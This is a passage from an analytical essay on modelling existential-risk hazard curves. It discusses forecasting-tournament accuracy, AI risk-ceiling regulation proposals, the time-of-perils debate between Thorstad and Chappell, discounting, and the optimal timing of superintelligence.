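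Part of the range may have another explanation. The lowest result is for a case he labels "post-alignment", which suggests a world where people have already made advanced AI safe. If so, the 1 percent and the 49 percent are partly estimates of different things. The study also has to link the extinction that forecasters were asked about to the unrecoverable collapse that it models, and the data provide almost no information about how strong that link is. Still, the simple table above gives a similarly wide range without either complication, so the main conclusion seems sound.

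### How far ahead is there evidence of skill?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all resolved by mid-2025, less than three years after the tournament ended. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the rule that extended trends.

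These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Neither rule would help much in forecasting a hazard rate. "No change" would predict that the present rate continues forever, and the other rule needs a trend to extrapolate, but nobody has observed one in the rate of extinction.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50.

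The superforecasters' errors about AI may mean that their hazard curve has the wrong shape. Their rate of extinction from AI is almost five times higher after 2050 than in the two decades before. If dangerous AI arrives sooner than they expected, some of that later risk belongs earlier, and the total may be higher too. Among superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey, the median risk from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent overall, but 1 percent if AI could replace human labour by 2070. But fast progress on benchmarks doesn't show that advanced AI would kill everyone, and many superforecasters doubted that it would for reasons unrelated to the speed of progress. Some thought, for example, that killing people in very remote places would be too hard to be worth the effort.

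The most accurate forecasters do not agree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risk, and none were statistically significant. The short-run results therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' rate of 0.013 percent a year or the experts' 0.079 percent.

The next questions resolve in 2030. They cover AI progress, climate and public health emergencies, and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. Even accurate forecasts on these questions would not demonstrate skill at the range needed for 2050 and later, and the rates for those years make up most of the area under the superforecasters' curve.

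Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group's forecast was more accurate. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving until then and the domain experts gave it 94 percent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.05 to 1.

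## How should forecast rates enter a risk assessment?

A risk assessment should use several hazard curves instead of one, because forecasts leave the later part of the curve uncertain. The assessor gives each curve a credence, calculates the probability of survival under each, and reports both how large the risk is and when it occurs.

### A worked assessment

The assessor begins by fixing the event and the period. In this example, the event is existential catastrophe from any cause, and the period is the next 200 years. The assessor then writes down some plausible hazard curves and decides how likely each one is. All of these numbers are invented:

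- Constant curve, credence 40 percent: the rate is 0.1 percent a year throughout.
- Rising curve, credence 30 percent: the rate starts at 0.05 percent a year and grows continuously at 2 percent a year.
- Falling curve, credence 30 percent: the rate is 0.3 percent a year for fifty years and 0.01 percent a year after that.

Next, the assessor calculates the probability of survival under each curve. For the rising curve, the cumulative hazard over a century is (0.0005/0.02)(e² − 1), or 0.160, so the chance of survival is 85.2 percent. Finally, the assessor averages the survival probabilities (not the rates), weighting each by the credence in its curve.

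| | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, constant curve | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| Survival, rising curve | 99.4% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 26.2% |
| Survival, falling curve | 97.0% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Survival, weighted average | 98.5% | 92.6% | 87.5% | 66.0% |
| Total risk | 1.5% | 7.4% | 12.5% | 34.0% |

The report should give the present rate, 0.145 percent a year, the total risk at each date, and the share of the risk that lies beyond the first decade. Here that share is 88 percent over a century and 96 percent over 200 years.

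Those shares need careful interpretation because nine of the ten decades in a century come after the first. Even a constant rate of 0.145 percent a year would put 89 percent of the century's risk in those nine decades. It therefore helps to say which curve the later risk comes from. In this example, the rising curve has a credence of only 30 percent but contributes 83 percent of the risk in the second century.

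### Forecasts that assume a policy

The falling curve requires something to bring the rate down after fifty years. Suppose this is an international inspection system that no government has yet agreed to, and that the rate would otherwise stay at 0.3 percent. The total risk over a century is 12.5 percent if governments create the system and 16.0 percent if they don't. Over 200 years, the figures are 34 and 43 percent.

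Each of these is a conditional forecast, because it assumes either that governments will create the system or that they won't. An unconditional forecast, which gives the overall risk of a catastrophe, also requires the probability that governments will create the system. If that probability is 50 percent, the risk over a century is 14.3 percent.

An assessor who reports only the 12.5 percent figure counts protection that nobody has yet provided. Readers might even conclude that the risk is too low to justify an inspection system, when the figure is that low only because it assumes one. The assessment should therefore name the safeguard and give the risk without it. If it uses Ord's example of a risk that falls by a tenth each century, it should likewise state the assumption that every generation keeps improving its protection.

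Subtracting the full benefit of a policy from an unconditional forecast is also a mistake. The system lowers the century's risk by 3.5 percentage points, from 16.0 to 12.5 percent. The unconditional forecast of 14.3 percent already includes half of that benefit, so subtracting 3.5 points from it would count that half twice.

Conditional forecasts do not always measure a policy's effect. Governments might agree to strict inspections only after a terrifying accident, so futures with inspections could be more dangerous on average than futures without them, even if inspections always reduce risk. To estimate the effect of inspections, a forecaster has to imagine the same world with and without them.

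The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published scenarios of both kinds. According to Semafor, the group predicted in its 2025 scenario that humanity would not survive if AI progress continued unchecked. *AI 2040* (2026) instead describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction", and says that without decisive action by the two governments, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Axios quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as saying that the world is currently on track for a "really scary status quo". Anyone who used 2040 as the group's forecast would be assuming an agreement that the two countries have not made.

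### A ceiling on monthly risk

The same group has proposed using forecast rates in regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes four ways for the US government to slow AI development. The authors think the best, if done well, is a limit on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1 percent a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because a single failure could be irreversible.

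The 1 percent comes from a worked example about moving from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the ceiling in place and the United States still ahead of China, the chance falls to around 40 percent. Assuming three leading companies, the AI Futures Project converts this into an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

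The ceiling of 0.95 percent a month for each company assumes a period of 18 months. It comes from converting a 40 percent risk to a cumulative hazard of 0.51 and dividing that among three companies and 18 months. But a ceiling would probably slow development, and if the period stretched to 30 months, the same total would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month.

The 75 percent forecast is conditional on development at full speed, and the 40 percent forecast on such a ceiling. Someone who gave the ceiling a one in five chance, and otherwise expected development at full speed, would put the risk of takeover at 68 percent.

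The authors acknowledge that 1 percent a month is enormously high in one sense, and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies at 1 percent a month each would create a risk of about 30 percent a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for damage to a reactor core is less than 0.01 percent a year, according to a footnote in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. But the authors say even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is changing so quickly.

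A ceiling on the monthly rate also does little to limit the total risk. Three companies that each stayed at 1 percent a month for 30 months would reach a cumulative hazard of 0.9, which is a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. The authors would set the maximum above 1 percent, because they expect the early months to be less dangerous than the average. Such a ceiling keeps the total risk low only if companies spend most of the period well below it.

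### Can a company that meets the ceiling now meet it later?

Gan builds a model on this example to ask whether developers could stay under a ceiling until the second milestone. The hazard rate is

h = (a + b·v) · e^(−K)

where a is the state hazard of the most capable existing system, b is the transition hazard for each unit of capability gained, v is the speed at which capability advances, and K is the stock of safety knowledge. More capable systems are more dangerous, so a and b rise with capability. Safety research raises K, and every 0.69 added to K halves the hazard.

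At full speed, the hazard rate climbs from 0.0047 a month at the first milestone to 1.20 a month at the second. Capability covers the first half of its range in about 15 months and the second half in only three. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last three months. The risk of catastrophe is 29 percent over the first 15 months and, if humanity survives them, 65 percent over the last three.

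Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The starting hazard is a tenth of that. Developers going at full speed would stay under the ceiling for 13 months without special effort, but by month 18 their hazard would be 24 times the ceiling. Thirteen months of compliance would show that the early systems were not very dangerous, without showing that anyone could make the later ones safe.

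To see what the later systems require, Gan starts from the state hazard of the most capable system, which would be 2.82 a month if nobody had ever done any safety research. Ignoring transition hazard, safety knowledge has to bring this below the ceiling:

2.82 · e^(−K) ≤ 0.0492, so K ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05

This means halving the hazard almost six times. Developers who devote the usual 5 percent of their computing power to safety research add 0.086 to K each month. They first hit the ceiling after 13 months, when K has reached about 1.13, little more than a quarter of the amount required for the final system.

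Devoting more computing power to safety research speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share devoted to it. Raising that share to 100%, twenty times the usual level, therefore speeds up learning by a factor of only 0.5 + 0.5√20, or about 2.74. K then grows by 0.236 a month and takes at least 17.2 months to reach 4.05.

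Developers have limited time because a rival country may overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so Gan adds 12 months to 18 for a deadline of 30 months. The 17.2 months fit within that deadline only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the model assumes. If it is less productive, no plan can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

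Even if safety research were 57 percent as productive as assumed, that would not be enough in practice, because the 57 percent figure requires using all computing power for safety, which leaves none for making AI more capable. Gan's safety-first plan starts with a year of safety research before development resumes, then gives all spare computing power to safety. It works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, it is unclear from the model whether any plan would work.

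A monthly ceiling gives companies little reason to build this knowledge early. The AI Futures Project concedes that its scheme may encourage companies to keep near-term risk low without adequately rewarding long-run safety research. To address this, assessors could ask each company for its expected hazard curve up to the final system and check whether its safety research is on schedule for the most dangerous part of the curve.

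An assessment also has to state whose actions it covers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two competing countries and finds that a monthly ceiling in the leading country can lower the risk from its own developers but raise the risk to the world. The ceiling slows the leader most when capability is high, and a rival that keeps racing can then catch up.

### Where the inputs come from

The 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, the three companies and the year that China would need are all judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The project offers its figures for speed and risk "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard AI will be to make safe.

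Other inputs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) are Gan's own assumptions, which the paper lists separately. They include an even split between state and transition hazard and the placement of 75 percent of the hazard in the second half of the capability range. The paper treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25 percent.

The whole argument depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan infers from the 40 percent figure. Gan interprets that figure as the risk given a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. With K growing by 0.086 a month, the pause multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, which cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 is a 40 percent risk. Gan chose 0.086 to produce this result.

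A different judgement would change the conclusion. If the Project had expected its scheme to reduce the risk only to 50 percent, the same method would imply that research is less productive, and the minimum time needed to meet the same ceiling would rise from 17 to 22 months. At 60 percent, it would rise to more than 31 months, longer than the deadline allows.

### Are distant rates too speculative to use?

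Any figure for total risk over a long period assumes some hazard curve, and people who don't choose one usually assume that the present rate will continue. So an assessor who considers later hazard rates too speculative cannot avoid speculation by using only the rates for which they have some evidence.

In Gan's scenario, holding the starting rate constant for 18 months would give a risk of 8 percent instead of 75. In the invented example, a constant rate of 0.145 percent a year gives 13.5 percent over a century, close to the 12.5 percent from the three curves, but only because the rising and falling curves happen to offset each other over that period. Over 200 years, the same constant rate gives 25 percent, while the three curves give 34.

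Stopping after ten years and treating the result as the whole risk is worse, since it assumes the rate is zero after that. An assessor can reasonably look only ten years ahead, but should then call the result a ten-year risk and make no claim about long-run safety.

A better response to the objection is to change the most doubtful assumptions and see which results change. The table does this for the invented example by varying the credence in the rising curve and adjusting the credence in the constant curve to keep their total the same.

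| Assumption about the rising curve | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (credence 30%, growth 2% a year) | 1.5% | 12.5% | 34% |
| Credence 10% | 1.5% | 11.5% | 23% |
| Credence 50% | 1.4% | 13.6% | 45% |
| Growth 1% a year | 1.4% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Growth 3% a year | 1.5% | 16.3% | 42% |

People who disagree about the rising curve can still agree on the ten-year risk and nearly agree on the risk over a century. For the risk over 200 years, the assessor should report the range from 20 to 45 percent, because the single figure of 34 percent depends too much on guesses about one curve.

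Some of Gan's results hold up well under such tests. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the minimum productivity needed to keep to both the ceiling and the deadline falls only from 57 to 50 percent of the assumed value. The warning about early compliance also holds if the hazard is spread evenly over the capability range, instead of three quarters of it falling in the second half. The monthly rate in Gan's formulas still rises 28-fold, from 0.017 to 0.48, because capability advances 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Doubt that AI progress will accelerate so sharply is therefore a better reason to reject the warning than doubt about how the hazard is distributed.

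Other results are less robust than they look. Gan finds the same 57 percent minimum whether the risk at full speed is 75, 25, 10 or 5 percent, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. At 25 percent, the ceiling is 0.0102 a month instead of 0.0492. A regulator would probably keep a fixed ceiling. With the ceiling fixed at 0.0492 and a 25 percent risk at full speed, the same formula would give a minimum of about 35 percent.

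Sensitivity tests can also show that a conclusion is not ready to use. Gan compares several policies under ten versions of how safety research works. In one policy, the government requires companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to safety research, which leaves less for making AI more capable. This lowers the risk of catastrophe in all ten versions, by 15 to 71 percentage points. Another policy, the ceiling, lowers the risk by as much as 74 points in one version but raises it by 24 in another, because developers with weak safety research have to slow down so much that they accumulate more hazard over the extra months.

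Even a result that holds in all ten versions depends on which versions the modeller tried. In these versions, safety research is always at least a quarter as productive as Gan assumes. If it is only a hundredth as productive, the minimum shares raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent, because slower development then prolongs the exposure and adds almost no protection. All ten versions also assume that safety knowledge reduces state and transition hazard in the same proportion. No test within the model can show what happens if that assumption is wrong, and even a wide range of results can't account for a hazard curve that nobody has thought of.

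When the answer changes within the plausible range, assessors can still identify which evidence would help most. In Gan's model, it is evidence about how much safety research reduces the hazard. If regulators can rule out only that this research is less than 69 percent as productive as assumed, keeping to the ceiling and the deadline means customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss falls to about 4 percent if regulators can rule out any productivity below the assumed value.

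## How does the future path of risk change what is worth doing?

Getting through this century is worth more if later centuries are safe, because humanity then has a long future. The value of reducing risk today therefore depends on the hazard rates of later centuries. Those rates also affect how much weight economists should give to distant benefits, and when it is best to take a risk that humanity has to take only once.

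### If the risk never changes

In his 2022 paper, Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity completes has the same value v, every century carries the same existential risk r, and nothing that happens after a catastrophe has any value. The chance of completing i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

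At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave every later century as it was. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which add up to v/r. The value of the reduction is therefore

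fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because, when risk is high, there is more of it to remove but the future saved is proportionally shorter. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

In this model, a high level of existential risk is no reason to give reducing it enormous importance, though many people who think the risk is very high treat it as one. Higher risk even makes an effort less valuable if the effort removes a fixed number of percentage points, because its value is then v times that number divided by r. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v at a risk of 0.2 percent, but only 0.005v at 20 percent.

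*High risk, low reward* also considers futures in which later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because more people are alive or their lives are better. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth.

| Value of the nth century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v (constant) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| nv | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
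| n²v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| n³v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth raises every figure, but far more when risk is low, because a civilisation at high risk rarely survives to the later, more valuable centuries. The last row could describe settlers who spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. A forum *Summary* of another paper by Thorstad reports a model of this kind by Christian Tarsney, in which reducing existential risk does more good than a near-term project only if the risk stays below about 1.34 percent per century. If settlers need a thousand years to establish themselves on each planet before moving on, the limit is about 0.145 percent.

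People might also reduce the risk in later centuries. Lowering it by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At 20 percent risk per century, a one-tenth reduction is worth 0.56v and a nine-tenths reduction is worth 45v, which are modest gains for a permanent change.

### If the risk falls later

The result is very different if humanity is in a time of perils. Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and then fall to a lower level q for good. The safe period is worth v(1 − q)/q to anyone who reaches it. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

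fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is the gain within the dangerous period and never exceeds fv. The second is the gain from being more likely to reach safety. It contains the added chance of surviving this century, fr, and the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries.

For r = 20 percent and f = one tenth, the formula gives the following values.

| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
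|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

With a later risk of 0.01 percent, the reduction is worth about 160 centuries if the peril lasts two centuries and about three centuries if it lasts twenty. (A sentence in *High risk, low reward* gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the paper's formula and table give 16.) The paper compares someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of dying over a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

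When the peril is short, a higher present risk can also make reducing that risk more valuable. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r = 1/N, so for a two-century peril the value of a one-tenth reduction keeps rising until the risk reaches 50 percent per century. With a later risk of 0.01 percent, this reduction is worth about 10v at a present risk of 1 percent and 160v at 20 percent. A higher estimate of present risk therefore supports spending more on safety, as long as later risk is expected to be low.

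### Cumulative risk and this century's risk

In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That future contains 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, so he concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

Thorstad objects that this calculation uses the cumulative risk over a billion years, which readers may mistake for the risk that people face now. If the risk per century is constant, lowering the cumulative risk by that amount requires a risk of at most about two in a million per century. Many authors estimate the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent, so the seemingly tiny change would require making the risk per century roughly 100,000 times lower.

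This is right if the risk is constant. At 20 percent per century, the chance of lasting ten million centuries, or a billion years, is a decimal point followed by about 969,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit, and eliminating this century's risk would multiply it by only 1.25. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to practically nothing after this century. Humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is then about 0.8 percent. Lowering this century's risk by one in a million, from 20 to 19.9999 percent, would be enough to raise that chance by one in 100 million. Bostrom's conclusion can therefore still hold, but only with an assumption about risk in later centuries that his calculation leaves out.

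The same omission can change which project looks best. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, ten billion people would live for another million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost under other assumptions. The first three rows below follow his method for a biological risk of 2 percent per century, and the last row adds a time of perils.

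| Assumption | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| No other risks, biological risk reduced in every century | $0.13 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk reduced in every century | $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk reduced in this century only | $250 |
| As in the row above, but total risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries | $0.25 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. If risk stays at 20 percent, a programme that affects only this century does worse than the charities. If risk starts at 20 percent but falls after two centuries, the same programme does four hundred times better.

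### Is a small credence enough?

Most people are unsure which path the risk will follow. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the time of perils hypothesis can therefore matter even if it is improbable. A 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes still makes the stakes high in expectation, unless another possibility offsets it.

The arithmetic supports him. Someone who gives 1 percent credence to a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.01 percent, and 99 percent to a constant risk of 20 percent, should value a one-tenth reduction at 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or 1.7v. That is 17 times its value under constant risk alone. If the later risk is one in a million per century, the same 1 percent credence makes the reduction worth about 160v. (Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates works in the same way.)

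Thorstad (2025) answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that the credence itself needs an argument. The version of the hypothesis behind the largest values consists of four claims: risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He does not find it obvious that the combination deserves a credence of 1 percent, or even one in 100,000. He points out that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, including one in which a dictator tortures everyone for a very long time. We can choose between such stories only by asking how plausible each one is.

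He also warns that repeating the move makes the conclusion depend on a much smaller probability. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, sometimes rely on a small credence in the hypothesis, another in large future populations, and a third in a moral or decision theory that favours their conclusion. If each credence is 1 percent and the three are independent, the chance that all three claims are true is one in a million.

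Chappell replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that Thorstad had called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive in his published paper, as if that were enough to set it aside. Chappell seems right that it isn't enough. Even Thorstad's earlier verdict of "probably false" is compatible with a credence of 40 percent. The version of the hypothesis worth 160v contributes more to expected value than constant risk does at any credence above about 0.06 percent, and doubts about particular mechanisms don't show that the credence should be lower.

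But Thorstad is right that the 1 percent figure can't be taken for granted. If someone gives each of his four claims a 30 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, all four together have a 0.8 percent chance and contribute 1.3v. At 10 percent each, they have a 0.01 percent chance and contribute 0.016v, less than constant risk does.

The two sides could make progress by asking how quickly credence should fall as the claimed level of safety rises. Each tenfold reduction in the later risk makes the future about ten times as valuable. The safest futures therefore dominate the calculation if each such reduction is half as credible as the one before, but they hardly matter if each is less than a tenth as credible.

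### Hazard as a reason to discount

A future benefit is worth nothing if nobody survives to enjoy it, so its expected value is its value multiplied by the survival probability S(t). A constant hazard rate therefore works like a discount rate of the same size.

The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, discounted future welfare at 0.1 percent a year only because future people might not exist. This rate implies a 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent, chance of extinction over a century. Economists who also apply *pure time preference* give future welfare less weight simply because it comes later.

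The table shows the present value of a benefit that would be worth 100 if humanity is there to receive it.

| Reason for discounting | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 0.1% a year | 90.5 | 36.8 | 0.005 |
| Risk of 20% per century | 80 | 10.7 | practically zero |
| Risk of 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% per century | 80 | 64 | 63 |
| Pure time preference of 3% a year | 5 | practically zero | practically zero |

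*High risk, low reward* suggests that people who want to give the far future less weight could appeal to a high existential risk instead of pure time preference, which many philosophers find hard to justify. If the risk stays high, it greatly reduces the weight of benefits thousands of years away, but it has much less effect over the next century, when even a 20 percent risk removes only a fifth of a benefit's value.

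If the hazard rate changes, the discount rate has to change with it. The correct discount factor is e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve up to the date of the benefit. If the risk is going to fall after two centuries, an economist who applies today's 20 percent per century forever would undervalue a benefit 10,000 years away by a factor of about three billion. If the rate is rising, discounting at today's lower rate gives distant benefits too much weight.

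The method has two further limits. The rate should count only catastrophes that would prevent the benefit. A permanent tyranny might be an existential catastrophe, but people living under it would still gain from a stable climate, so an estimate like Ord's one in six, which includes such outcomes, would discount that gain too heavily. The survival curve also can't serve as a fixed discount factor for a project that reduces existential risk, because the project is meant to change that curve.

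### When to take a one-off risk

Sometimes people can end a continuing danger by taking a single large risk. If the large risk shrinks as they prepare, they have a reason to wait, but they face the continuing danger until they act. Bostrom cites Binder's 2021 minimal model of this choice. Its example is superintelligence, which could end other existential risks if it goes well and cause extinction if it doesn't.

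Let h be the background hazard rate, and let the transition risk start at p₀ and fall continuously at a rate k, so that it is p = p₀e^(−kT) after T years. Suppose that success removes all later hazard and that only humanity's survival counts. The chance of surviving if people act in year T is

e^(−hT) × (1 − p₀e^(−kT))

Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor at a proportional rate h and raises the second at a proportional rate kp/(1 − p). The best moment to act is when the two are equal, which gives

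p = h/(h + k)

People should wait until the transition risk falls to this threshold, then act. The table is based on an assumed transition risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year.

| Background hazard | Threshold | Best wait | Survival after that wait | Survival if people act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.2% | 92 years | 98.9% | 80% |
| 0.1% a year | 2.0% | 46 years | 93.6% | 80% |
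| 1% a year | 16.7% | 3.6 years | 80.3% | 80% |
| 1.25% a year or more | 20% or more | none | 80% | 80% |

A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year justifies waiting about 46 years, and a hazard of 1 percent justifies waiting less than four. At 1 percent, that short wait hardly improves the odds, but waiting 46 years would cut humanity's chance of survival to 62 percent. An estimate of total existential risk can't be used for the background hazard, h, if it includes the danger from the transition, since that would count the danger twice.

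The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent, it is 79 years if the transition risk falls by 1 percent a year, but only 18 years if the risk falls by 20 percent a year, because the safety work is done sooner. If the risk falls by 0.4 percent a year or less, people should act at once, since waiting adds at least as much danger as it removes.

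The best time to take a one-off gamble also depends on how the background hazard changes. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and grows by 3 percent a year, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with 46 if the hazard stayed constant. If it starts at 0.2 percent and shrinks by 3 percent a year, the best wait is about 81 years, compared with 33 if it stayed constant. Humanity's chance of survival in the shrinking case is 93.8 percent, hardly better than the 93.6 percent it would have if nobody ever took the gamble. The gamble is valuable mainly because of the hazard that would otherwise remain, so most of the reason to take it disappears if that hazard is expected to fall by itself.

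Some danger might also remain after success. If success only halved a constant background hazard of 0.1 percent, someone who wanted to maximise humanity's expected lifetime should wait about 60 years instead of 46.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count. Most of the continuing danger to them is ordinary death. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, which gives a mortality rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. He expects superintelligence to cure ageing and lower the rate to m₁ = 1/1,400 if it goes well, and to kill everyone if it goes badly.

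Compared with never building it, building it immediately would raise people's life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is roughly the 40 years they have already. When people can also choose the date, the threshold that maximises life expectancy is

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

This is nearly the same formula as before, with mortality in place of the hazard of extinction. At k = 5 percent a year, the threshold is about 32 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, it is therefore best to act immediately, whereas the best wait was 46 years with a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is about 9 years for existing people and 65 years for humanity's survival.

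Both calculations can use the same forecast of the danger from superintelligence. Their results differ because a year's delay would mean the deaths of 2.5 percent of the people now alive but only a 0.1 percent risk of ending humanity. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this analysis, and he notes that when future generations are counted, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

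His result also depends on how mortality changes in the future. If ordinary medicine first reduced death rates to a tenth of their present level, the threshold would fall to 3.4 percent and the best wait would rise from zero to about 35 years. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year has a smaller effect, lowering the threshold from 32 to 23 percent. A better quality of life after success favours acting earlier.

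In a more detailed version, the transition risk falls at a varying rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have the finished system to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If safety research sped up less than he expects, a short pause would achieve less, and whether a longer one was worthwhile would again depend on how fast the risk was falling and whose survival counted.
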